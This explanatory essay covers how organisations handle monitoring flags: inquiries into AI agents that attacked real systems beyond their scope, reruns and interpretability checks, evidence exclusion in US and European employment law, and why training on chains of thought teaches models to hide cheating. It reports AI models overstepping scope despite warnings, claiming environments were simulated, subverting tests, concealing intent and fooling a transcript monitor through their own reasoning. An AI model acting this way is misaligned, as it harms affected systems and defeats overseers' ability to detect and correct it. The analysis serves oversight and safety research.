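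The model's belief about whether its targets were real did make some difference, though. When one line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to put it. The model seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

Reminders of the rules quickly became less effective. One message told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

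Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Telling Opus 4.7 that it had no permission worked, but more proof that the company was real changed nothing because the model had already recognized this. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt might well have prevented that incident. Such a statement would probably have been less effective with Mythos 5, which often continued after a reminder.

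The reruns also suggest that the July account was partly right about operational failures. The internal research model had searched for other targets after the test environment shut down its assigned one. When researchers added an instruction saying it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to give up, but the harness wasn't set up to let it.

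Järviniemi and colleagues tested Mythos 5 in the AISI incident by editing the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

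This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one clear line always stopped the original upload. The tests differed in several ways, but the position of the warning plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next step, while AISI's warning was in a summary that got further from the model's current step as it worked.

Reruns have limits too. A run that starts halfway through contains the model's earlier misconduct, and the model may continue the pattern. The simulated computers may also be unconvincing. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. As models get better at recognising tests, reruns without misconduct will become weaker evidence that a model is safe. AISI still advises evaluators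 to treat misconduct in a rerun as important evidence, even if the model wrote that its surroundings were fake.

### Looking at internal activations

Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

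Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description included a signal that the environment was real, although no such doubt appeared in the nearby text. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable sentences.

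These results fall well short of proof that the model secretly knew. The autoencoder's output is sometimes made up, so the 19% means little without a false positive rate from runs in which the model really was in a simulation. The gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is also small. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, and they are not yet a sound basis for a finding.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the reruns deserve more weight in deciding what caused an action, since taking the model's statements at face value led to the July mistake. The company also used other models to classify most of the outputs and couldn't check them all by hand. Classification errors matter less for reruns, because a grader that is too harsh will usually be about equally harsh on both versions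 of a transcript, so the comparison between them stays roughly accurate.

### Would the monitors have caught it?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The figures are the share of the model's actions or turns that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model described the harm | About 50% during the attack |
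| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Cyber classifiers, which look for hacking by users | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The cyber classifiers would have ended each session almost immediately because the instructions described an attack. This is less impressive than it looks, since they would also end a properly contained test, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor to detect sandbox escapes, and it reliably detected all three incidents. That is encouraging, although its builders already knew what they were looking for.

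The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. The monitor is a Claude model instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It read Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated and treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

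A monitor should not treat a model's own explanation as corroboration, just as an auditor would not accept a suspect's. But removing the chain of thought everywhere would be a mistake, because the offline monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. It would be better to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send the transcript to a person when the results differ.

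People can also dismiss a correct flag. In separate work on training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic was investigating its own product and had commercial reasons to prefer some explanations, so it signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement announced in September runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

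Access to transcripts may not be enough to check a flag. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined during six days at OpenAI were spoofed. An investigator therefore needs records that the model could not have written, such as network logs or the affected company's server records.

The reviewer's right to publish also matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different piece of Anthropic's work for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that this had happened. Anthropic's September announcement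 describes METR's access to the incidents in some detail but leaves out who controls what METR may publish.

### An ordinary flag about an agent

Most companies will never run an inquiry this large, but they can use the same methods on a smaller flag, such as the one in the first example, where an agent assigned to fix a failing test opened another project's password file.

The reviewer first saves the transcript, the prompt and the exact version of the model, because nobody can repeat the run without them. She then checks the server's log, which the agent can't edit. The log shows that the agent opened the file, and it contains no sign that anyone used the passwords. In its chain of thought, the agent wrote that the test needed a password for a shared database. The reviewer asks the engineer, who confirms that the test needed one but says she never meant the agent to open the other project's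 files.

So far this is much like checking a flag about a person. But the reviewer can also copy the project into a sealed environment, replace the passwords with fake ones and run the task 40 times in each of three versions:

| Version | Runs in which the agent opened the file |
|---|---|
| The original instructions | 31 of 40 |
| The same, plus "Do not open files outside this project" | 2 of 40 |
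| The original instructions, with a test that needs no password | 0 of 40 |

The agent seems to open the file because the task requires it and no instruction forbids it, so the main cause is the missing instruction. But even when given the instruction, the agent ignored it twice, so the company should also change the file's permissions. The reviewer can reach this finding without deciding whether the agent meant to steal anything.

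A model's output varies from run to run, so these reruns can estimate how often a model would do something but can't prove why it did it on one occasion. They also become impossible if the supplier withdraws that version of the model. Even so, no employer could get a table like this for a human employee.

### Intent and responsibility

A finding of fraud against a person usually depends on intent, but it isn't clear what intent would consist of in an AI model. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about how much weight to give its account of its own reasoning. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers, attacked despite signs of harm and wrote arguments that it was harmless. Someone could describe this as lying, self-deception or a trained habit of finishing tasks, and the existing evidence doesn't show which description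 is correct.

An operator deciding whether to use a model again mostly needs to know when it misbehaves and what stops it, and reruns can show this reasonably well. Intent matters more for assigning blame, which is better directed at the people involved. An interviewee told Scientific American that people must take responsibility for agents, since people create them and give them their tasks.

The inquiry found one such decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. It worried that these tasks made the model lazy. In tests, the version without them was slightly worse aligned, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. It now considers leaving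 out the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks scored about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Leaving out the tasks probably isn't the whole cause, and Anthropic says it could not find a single cause.

### Does a model have a claim to fair procedure?

The case for such a claim starts from uncertainty about the moral status of AI systems. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Retraining or retiring such a system because of a false accusation could wrong it. Waldron's argument that a legal decision should treat its subject as someone able to give reasons might also apply. When researchers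 told the internal research model that its reasoning looked biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer, and in 28% of them it also changed its conclusion about whether its environment was real.

A sceptic would reply that training can make a model agreeable without giving it a point of view. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that treating machines as persons lets the people who build and own them escape responsibility. It is also unclear who would hold the claim, since the run that attacked PyPI is over and the same weights have produced a huge number of other runs that did nothing wrong. If the model's answers change with the wording of the question, it is hard to know which to accept as its defence.

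The two sides would disagree about fairly little in practice, since an investigator who only wants to be accurate already has reason to hear the model's explanation and test it. A claim to fair procedure also wouldn't be a good reason to delay pausing a dangerous model, because the company can undo a pause as long as it keeps the weights.

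## Deciding whether the evidence may be used at all

The sales manager who asked security for an employee's login times now has 22 accurate records that he had no permission to see. Ignoring them seems wasteful, particularly if the employee was late, but if he may use them, other managers will learn to look first and ask permission afterwards. American criminal courts have argued about this problem for more than a century, and their rule is stricter than any that most employers face.

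### The American exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches but doesn't specify what should happen to the evidence they produce. In 1911 police in Kansas City searched Fremont Weeks's home without a warrant, and a federal marshal took some of his letters from it later that day. Prosecutors used the letters to convict him of sending lottery tickets by post. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that the trial court should have returned the letters when he asked.

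*Weeks* applied only to federal officers. In 1957, police in Cleveland forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house while looking for a bombing suspect. They waved a paper that they called a warrant, but prosecutors never produced a warrant in court. The police found obscene books and pictures, and a jury convicted her of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) and extended the exclusionary rule to state courts, which hear most American criminal cases.

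The rule also covers evidence that the police find by following up an unlawful search. Lawyers call this evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree". If officers unlawfully search a flat and find a key to a storage unit full of stolen goods, prosecutors normally can't use the goods either. They can use them if the police also found the unit independently, or would have found it anyway, or if the link between the search and the goods is weak enough.

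#### The good-faith exception

In 1981 an informant told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs from their home. Officers watched several houses, and an experienced investigator wrote a long application for a warrant. Several prosecutors reviewed the application, and a judge issued the warrant. The searches found large quantities of drugs, but a second judge later decided that the application did not give enough reason to search. The informant had no record of reliability, and some of his information was five months old.

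By six votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984) let prosecutors use evidence that officers obtain by reasonably relying on a warrant that later proves invalid. The majority reasoned that excluding it would punish the police for a judge's mistake. The exception does not apply in four situations:

- The officer misled the judge with statements that he knew were false, or recklessly ignored whether they were true.
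- The judge abandoned any neutrality and acted as a rubber stamp.
- The application gave so little reason to search that no reasonable officer could have relied on it.
- The warrant was obviously defective, for instance because it didn't specify where to search.

The Supreme Court later applied similar reasoning to a computer error. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database showed a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months earlier. They found drugs and a gun. A five-to-four majority allowed the evidence because the error was isolated negligence, but suggested that recurring or systemic negligence might lead to a different result.

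An employer can sensibly apply the reasoning in these cases to its own mistakes. An analyst who follows a properly approved authorisation should be able to use what she finds, even if a lawyer later discovers a flaw in the approval, but a manager who never asked for approval has none to rely on. A retention setting that fails once is like the error in *Herring*, while one that fails every year suggests that the company tolerates the failure.

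### Three reasons to exclude evidence

Courts and scholars have defended excluding evidence as a way to deter misconduct, protect the integrity of the tribunal, and vindicate the breached right. These reasons often support different decisions about whether to admit evidence from an unauthorized monitor.

American judges now give deterrence as the main reason for excluding evidence. That reason applies strongly to the sales manager, who wanted the login times to discipline someone. If he can't use them for that, he has little reason to ask for them. Deterrence applies weakly when a technician forgets to switch on automatic deletion. Suppose the company then finds evidence that someone used a stolen account in a log it should have deleted two weeks earlier. Excluding the log would hardly make the technician more careful, because he gains nothing from the case against that person.

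The integrity argument concerns the body that decides. A disciplinary panel looks hypocritical if it punishes an employee for breaking company rules using evidence that her manager broke company rules to get, even if the manager has since left and there is nobody to deter. But the argument can also favour using evidence. A panel would probably lose the staff's trust faster if it refused to watch a clear recording of an assault because someone had installed the camera without the right signature. The majority in *Leon* similarly warned that applying the exclusionary rule indiscriminately could breed disrespect for the law.

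Vindication means putting the victim, as far as possible, in the position she would have been in if nobody had breached her right. The majority in *Leon* rejected this reason for excluding evidence, arguing that an unlawful search does all its harm when it happens and that using the results in court does no new wrong. That is plausible for a search of a car boot, but much less so for intimate messages, since reading them aloud at a hearing repeats the injury.

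If evidence is excluded to uphold a person's right, that person should be able to waive the right. The employee may want to use the same logs to show that she was still working at 21:00 on the days she started late, and the company should let her. Another employee who appears in the logs cannot base a claim on the breach of the first employee's rights. Under American law, too, a defendant can object to evidence from an unlawful search only if she was a victim of that search.

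An AI agent probably has no rights that excluding a transcript would protect, and exclusion can't deter the agent from anything. If one team monitors another team's agent without permission and sees it deleting backups, the monitoring team should stop the agent. It may still be appropriate to exclude what the transcript contains about people, such as an engineer's complaint about her boss.

For the 22 late logins, all three reasons favour exclusion. The company also loses little by excluding them, because it would be able to collect better evidence within weeks under a new authorisation. The manager suspected she was starting late before he saw the logs, so a new check need not rely on them. Someone else should run it, though, since he now knows which days to ask about.

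### The guilty who go free

The main objection to exclusion is that it lets guilty people escape because someone else broke a rule. In *Leon*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a study estimating that exclusion led prosecutors to drop or lose the cases of between 0.6% and 2.35% of people arrested for serious crimes. For serious drug charges, which depend heavily on physical evidence, the estimate was 2.8% to 7.1%. Many researchers thought these effects were insubstantial, but the majority replied that the small percentages still amounted to a large number of people.

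Exclusion also does nothing for the innocent. If the sales manager had searched the login times of 40 employees and found one who was late, excluding the evidence would help only that employee, although the other 39 suffered the same intrusion. The benefit doesn't match the size of the wrong either, because someone who stole a stapler and someone who stole €500,000 could both escape punishment over the same missing signature.

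Damages, fines and discipline avoid these problems in principle, but they often fail in practice. People rarely find out that a manager has looked at their data, and those who do may struggle to prove a loss. Even Bărbulescu received no damages. A regulator can fine a company, but it will hear about few of these cases. Discipline depends on a senior manager, who may welcome the evidence that the improper search produced.

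A reasonable compromise is to exclude the evidence when the alleged misconduct is minor and allow it when excluding it would leave a serious danger in place. Whoever allows the evidence should refer the breach for discipline in the same written decision, because otherwise the company will probably never refer it.

### Why the rule doesn't bind private employers

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company had dismissed a senior employee, J. C. McDowell, for alleged fraud. Its representatives broke into his desk and safes, took his private papers and gave some to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let the government keep those papers for use against him, because no official had taken part in the break-in.

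An American company can generally use what an unauthorised monitor finds, unless another law or a contract prevents it, and so can a prosecutor who receives the results from the company. That can change if the police asked the company to search, because the company may then count as an agent of the state. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a provider's system automatically matched to its database but that no employee had looked at.

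The Fourth Amendment applies to government employers when they search their staff's desks or computers. But evidence from an unlawful search isn't automatically excluded from a disciplinary case. The Supreme Court has refused to extend the exclusionary rule to several kinds of proceedings outside the criminal trial, reasoning that the extra deterrence wouldn't justify the harm of excluding evidence.

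### Hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket

European courts usually ask how serious the intrusion was and what the employer's reason for it was. In 2009 the manager of a supermarket near Barcelona found that stock worth about €82,000 had gone missing in five months. He installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, but told the staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days the hidden cameras had recorded thefts, and the company dismissed 14 employees, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019).

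Spanish law requires courts to exclude evidence obtained in breach of a fundamental right, so the courts first had to decide whether the hidden cameras breached the employees' right to privacy. They held that the cameras did not, because the manager had reasonable suspicions of serious misconduct, filming could confirm them, no less intrusive method would have worked, and he limited the filming to the tills and a short period. Failing to tell the staff might have exposed the company to an administrative penalty, but it didn't make the recordings inadmissible.

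Five of the employees took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. A smaller panel found in 2018 that Spain had failed to protect their privacy, but in October 2019 the Grand Chamber disagreed by 14 votes to 3. Northeastern University's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees' Privacy* (2019) explains that the majority found a "weighty justification" for the secrecy and noted that the employees had not used their remedies under Spanish data protection law. A minority thought the supermarket should have gone to the police. Employment Law Worldview called this view "somewhat naïve" given how much money the supermarket was losing.

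There was also evidence besides the recordings. Several employees had confessed to a union representative, and an expert had compared the footage with the tills' records of what customers paid for. One woman's face never appeared on camera, but the sales receipts from her till showed that she was involved. The judgment is therefore a weaker precedent for an employer whose only evidence is an alert from a hidden monitor.

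The point about unused remedies is less convincing than the rest. The employees could have complained to the data protection agency, and it might have fined the supermarket, but they would still have lost their jobs.

### Keyloggers and factory gates in Germany

Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has barred evidence from one employer's computer surveillance and allowed video evidence from another, although both employers had told staff something about the monitoring.

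In April 2015, a web developer's employer announced that it would log all internet traffic and the use of its systems. It then installed a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke, on his computer. Orrick's *Germany* reports that the program also took regular screenshots and that he had not consented to it. When the company confronted him, he admitted to some private use, saying he had worked on a computer game and handled emails for his father's business, mostly during breaks. The company dismissed him.

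In July 2017 the judges barred the keylogger evidence. *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017) reports their ruling that an employer may not secretly record everything an employee types unless it has a concrete suspicion, based on facts about that employee, of a crime or another serious breach of duty. The judges did consider what the employee in this case had admitted, but found it not serious enough to justify dismissing him without a warning.

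The court objected to the keylogger because it recorded everything without a concrete suspicion of a serious breach, not just because it was secret. A month earlier, in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 597/16* (2017), the same judges had held that an employer with such a suspicion may sometimes have a detective watch an employee covertly. Schreiner (2018) concludes in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* that employers must not keep staff under constant surveillance. Software that saves every remote worker's keystrokes in case someone misbehaves would have much the same problem.

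The video case concerned an overtime shift at a foundry on 2 June 2018. A worker entered through the factory gate before the shift, and his employer later accused him of leaving before it started and still claiming the pay. The employer had checked the gate camera's recordings after an anonymous tip. A sign and the camera itself made the filming obvious. But according to FRA's *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22*, a summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, the worker argued that the sign said the company would keep recordings for only 96 hours.

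Lower courts refused to consider the video. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 296/22* (June 2023) overturned that decision and sent the case back for a new hearing. The judges held that courts should normally accept openly recorded video of a deliberate breach, even if the employer did not fully comply with data protection law. A worker who knows about a camera and cheats in front of it can't invoke privacy simply to escape the consequences. Courts can still exclude video if the surveillance itself is a grave violation, such as filming in toilets or filming people continuously so that they have nowhere to retreat. They might also be able to exclude it if the employer had led staff to believe that it would not record deliberate misconduct.

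A German labour court might well consider even a video that the employer should have deleted months earlier as evidence. The judges thought damages and fines should normally be enough to deal with the breach of data protection law, and would consider excluding the evidence only if those remedies were wholly inadequate.

The judgment also limits what a negotiated authorisation can do. The foundry had a 2007 agreement with its works council on electronic attendance records, which the lower court read as ruling out any evaluation of data about individuals. But the Federal Labour Court held that an employer and a works council cannot stop a court from hearing evidence. The model authorisation for the 400-person company bans using security logs to check attendance, but that ban wouldn't keep the logs out of a German court. It could still bind the company's own disciplinary panel, if the company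 is willing to enforce it. A works council that accepts monitoring in exchange for limits on its use should ask for penalties that apply when a manager breaks those limits.

#### What EU law adds

In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an employer that had used a former employee's username and password to log in to her private eBay account. The employer found that she had sold goods it claimed to own. The judges held that the GDPR doesn't prevent a national court from using unlawfully obtained evidence (ACA-Europe, 2026). Admissibility depends on national law, but before showing the data to the parties or anyone else, the national court must check that it discloses no more than necessary.

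The decision is narrow because it rests on a court's legal duty to rule on the evidence that the parties bring, and a manager has no such duty. An employer that wants to use the eBay data in a disciplinary meeting still needs its own lawful basis under the GDPR, and winning in court later wouldn't make the original breach lawful. Heuking's *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026), a German law firm's note for employers, warns that they may still face damages, fines and orders to erase the data.

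### Keeping a model's reasoning out of its training

Developers of AI models exclude some evidence for a different reason, which is to keep its source reliable. Similarly, under lawyer–client privilege, courts give up some useful evidence about what people tell their lawyers so that people will keep speaking frankly to them.

The source here is the model's chain of thought. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used one language model to read the chain of thought and actions of another that was learning to write software. They gave the second model partly finished programs and told it to make all the tests pass. It sometimes cheated by subverting the tests, and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so. The monitor was very successful at flagging these cases.

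Punishing the model for such thoughts seems an obvious next step. But when the researchers penalised them, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a *grader* (another program, often a language model) scores each attempt and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an attempt earns one point if the tests pass and loses one if the model writes that it is cheating. The task is hard, so honest attempts succeed 30% of the time:

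| Behaviour | Average points for passing | Penalty | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest attempt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheating, without writing it down | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes cheating openly score worse than honesty, but cheating without writing about it scores best. Training reinforces whichever attempts score highest, so the model doesn't need to plan this or even understand that a monitor exists. After enough training, the monitor may report very little cheating because the model has stopped writing about it.

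This loss matters because a written plan often reveals more than the actions do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But Anthropic found in its inquiry that one of its monitors did much better on Mythos 5 when it could not see the reasoning.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

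In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the chains of thought of several models it had since released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this by running a new system that automatically detects such mistakes over past training. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made the models substantially harder to monitor.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read a draft of the disclosure before publication and mostly agreed with it. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence in detail ("CoT" means chain of thought). Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and tests found no serious damage to monitors' ability to read the models. OpenAI also deliberately trained models with pressure applied to their chains of thought.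 All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, but the training did not substantially change the kinds of reasoning the researchers examined.

Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Part of the remaining concern is that even a small effect on the scores could add up. Its review made a rough estimate on cautious assumptions. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 1.5% of it was affected, and seeing the reasoning completely changed 1% of those scores, then the pressure was roughly equivalent to fully grading the reasoning in

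$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens. That is a tiny share of the run, but it may still be more than in almost all the published experiments on how quickly such training damages a chain of thought. OpenAI left the real scale of its training out of the disclosure because the figure is commercially sensitive.

A rare warning sign could also disappear unnoticed. Suppose a model wrote about a dangerous goal in one run in 1,000 before the mistake and never afterwards. Even before the mistake, a test of 500 runs would have had about a 61% chance of finding nothing, so comparing results from before and after would reveal little. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly concerning, at perhaps 3%. Even then, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something damaging.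 The greater harm would be losing early evidence that something was wrong with the models, and later models might inherit the problem by training on their outputs.

The review's conclusion seems fair, but it depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood said that a reader who assumed the worst wherever OpenAI had withheld information would not find the evidence convincing. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions after reading a draft of the review, which is a good argument for seeking outside review before publication.

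According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made a similar mistake that affected a larger share of its training, 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on being able to read models' reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority. Any developer that does rely on it should automatically check which graders can see the reasoning, since two leading companies failed to notice the mistake for several models.

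### What a developer may still do with a flag

The restriction applies to rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the reasoning can still block an action, stop a run or alert a person. Investigators can use the monitor's flag to decide what to examine, and the company can delay a release because of what they find. Engineers can also repair a test that a model has learned to cheat. Unlike a criminal court that has to acquit because evidence was excluded, the developer can deal with the danger without training on the excluded evidence.

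Derived evidence is harder to handle. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and mentions it in its reasoning in 80 of them. The monitor flags those 80, investigators confirm the cheating from the record of the model's actions, and the developer penalises the actions. Even though the penalty doesn't refer to the reasoning, the model still does better by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, because the other 20 runs go unpenalised.

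A better approach is to use the 80 flags to learn what the cheating looks like, build a check that reads only actions, and apply it to every run. If the check catches 60% of cheating regardless of what the model wrote, staying silent about cheating no longer helps the model avoid a penalty. The check is a bit like an independent source in American law, although the developer got the idea from the excluded evidence.

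Other uses fall in between. Removing flagged runs from a later model's training examples favours silent cheating, just as a penalty does. Choosing the least-flagged of eight trained versions also favours it, though one choice exerts far less pressure than scoring millions of runs. A team that chooses this way after every small change should treat those choices as training.

### The case against the restriction

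The most direct argument for training on chains of thought is that they contain some of the best evidence of misconduct. A developer that sees a model planning to cheat and does nothing in training to discourage it may release a model that cheats. According to this argument, the developer should train the plan away if it can. OpenAI's experiment is strong evidence against this argument, because penalising the thoughts mostly failed to remove the behaviour. But the experiment covered only one set of tasks, and a better method might work.

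Chains of thought are also unreliable before anyone trains on them. AEI, an American think tank, describes tests in which Anthropic gave models hints to the answers. The models often used the hints without mentioning them and sometimes made up other justifications. A sceptic could fairly ask why developers should give up a training signal to protect a record that is already unreliable.

Redwood's reviewer objects that outside campaigners and company staff could put too much effort into enforcing this one restriction. Models often learn from the outputs of earlier models and may copy reasoning that is already hard to monitor. Training that scores only a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. Either of these may affect a model's reasoning more than a small amount of accidental grading does.

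Some reassuring evidence suggests that models can't easily hide their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI now measures how well a model can deliberately control its chain of thought, and that reasoning models almost universally fail at it. Training may still be harmful, because it can change what a model writes even if the model can't deliberately control it.

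On balance, the restriction is worth keeping. A developer that follows it gives up fairly little, because it can still penalise bad actions. Nobody knows how to restore a chain of thought that training has made misleading. The developer still has to measure how much its monitors miss.

### Choosing what the evidence may be used for

The right decision is often to allow some uses of the evidence and refuse others. This table covers internal decisions, where the law leaves the organisation a choice. Someone other than the manager who wants the evidence should apply the table.

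| Defect in collection | Possible uses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A proper body approved the monitoring, but its approval later proves defective | Everything it approved, unless someone misled it or the defect was obvious | Staff reasonably relied on the approval, so exclusion would deter nobody. |
| Nobody approved this use, and the alleged misconduct is minor | None against the subject, who may use the evidence in her own defence | Exclusion removes the reason to snoop, and the organisation can collect new evidence properly. |
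| Nobody approved this use, but the evidence shows a serious danger | Interim measures; a sanction if someone independent agrees in writing and refers the breach for discipline | Ignoring the danger could hurt other people. |
| The monitoring was secret, but a concrete suspicion justified it and it was brief and narrow | Investigation and, with corroboration, a sanction | Notice would have defeated a legitimate purpose. |
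| The monitoring was secret and constant, without a concrete suspicion, or covered somewhere such as a toilet | None, except to prevent serious harm | Using the evidence would repeat a grave intrusion. |
| The organisation kept the record too long by mistake | Serious cases only; otherwise it deletes the record | One mistake shouldn't defeat a serious case, but repeated ones suggest that the limit means nothing. |
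| Nobody tested the monitor for this purpose, or the record is incomplete | A reason to look for other evidence | The evidence may be wrong, however properly someone collected it. |
| Someone read an AI agent's transcript without authority | Stopping the agent and fixing the fault, but no action against people who appear in the transcript | The agent has no established privacy right, but the people do. |
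| The flag depends on a model's chain of thought | Blocking, stopping, investigating and repairing, but no reward or penalty in training | Training on the reasoning may teach the model to hide what the monitor needs to see. |

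## Setting the proof and authority each action needs

Once an organisation has decided it may use a flag, it still has to decide which actions the flag can justify. A 2% chance that an AI agent is stealing passwords may be a good reason to pause it for an hour, but nobody should lose a job over a 2% chance of theft. The proof an action needs depends on how bad it would be to act wrongly or to hold back wrongly.

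### The threshold rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the misconduct really happened. $W$ is the cost of acting wrongly, when the subject did nothing, and $M$ is the cost of wrongly holding back, when the subject did it. Acting is a mistake only if the subject is innocent, so its expected cost is $(1-p)W$. Holding back is a mistake only if the subject is guilty, so its expected cost is $pM$. Acting is better when

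$$pM > (1-p)W$$

Adding $pW$ to both sides gives $p(W+M) > W$, so the organisation should act when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

The rule depends only on the ratio of $W$ to $M$, which helps because people can often compare two harms without assigning a number to either. The American law professor John Kaplan derived a similar rule for jurors in 1968.

| Action | W : M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing an AI agent's session | 1 : 99 | 1% |
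| Withdrawing a model | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Dismissing a worker | 9 : 1 | 90% |

These ratios are only illustrations. A ratio of 9:1 means the employer considers dismissing one innocent worker as bad as keeping nine guilty ones.

In the session example, 1.9% of the monitor's flags were correct. That is above the 1% needed to justify a pause, so the company should pause every flagged session, even though about 98% of the pauses will be mistakes. Over a year, it would make about 5,000 needless pauses, for a loss of about 5,000 units, but it would stop 95 bad sessions that would have caused a loss of 99 units each, or 9,405 units in total.

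The second check raised precision to 46%, just short of the 50% needed to withdraw the model over one session. Two such sessions by the same model would be enough if their errors are unrelated, because the chance that at least one is real is $1 - 0.54^2$, or about 71%.

The result for pausing could easily change with the estimates of $M$ and $W$. $M$ should include only the harm that a pause would prevent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on the company's models, warns that an agent may finish an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. If half the harm has already happened when the pause takes effect, $M$ falls to 49.5 and the threshold rises to just under 2%. The monitor's flags would then no longer justify a pause by themselves. $W$ can also be larger than it looks. Stopping an agent halfway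 through moving a customer database might leave the database unusable. If that makes a wrongful pause ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9% with $M$ at its original value.

Whoever chooses the ratio may have a stake in its value. When an employer considers dismissing someone, the worker bears most of $W$ and the employer bears most of $M$, so an employer that estimates the ratio during a case will probably set it too low. It would be better for the employer to write the thresholds into the authorisation.

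### Legal standards of proof

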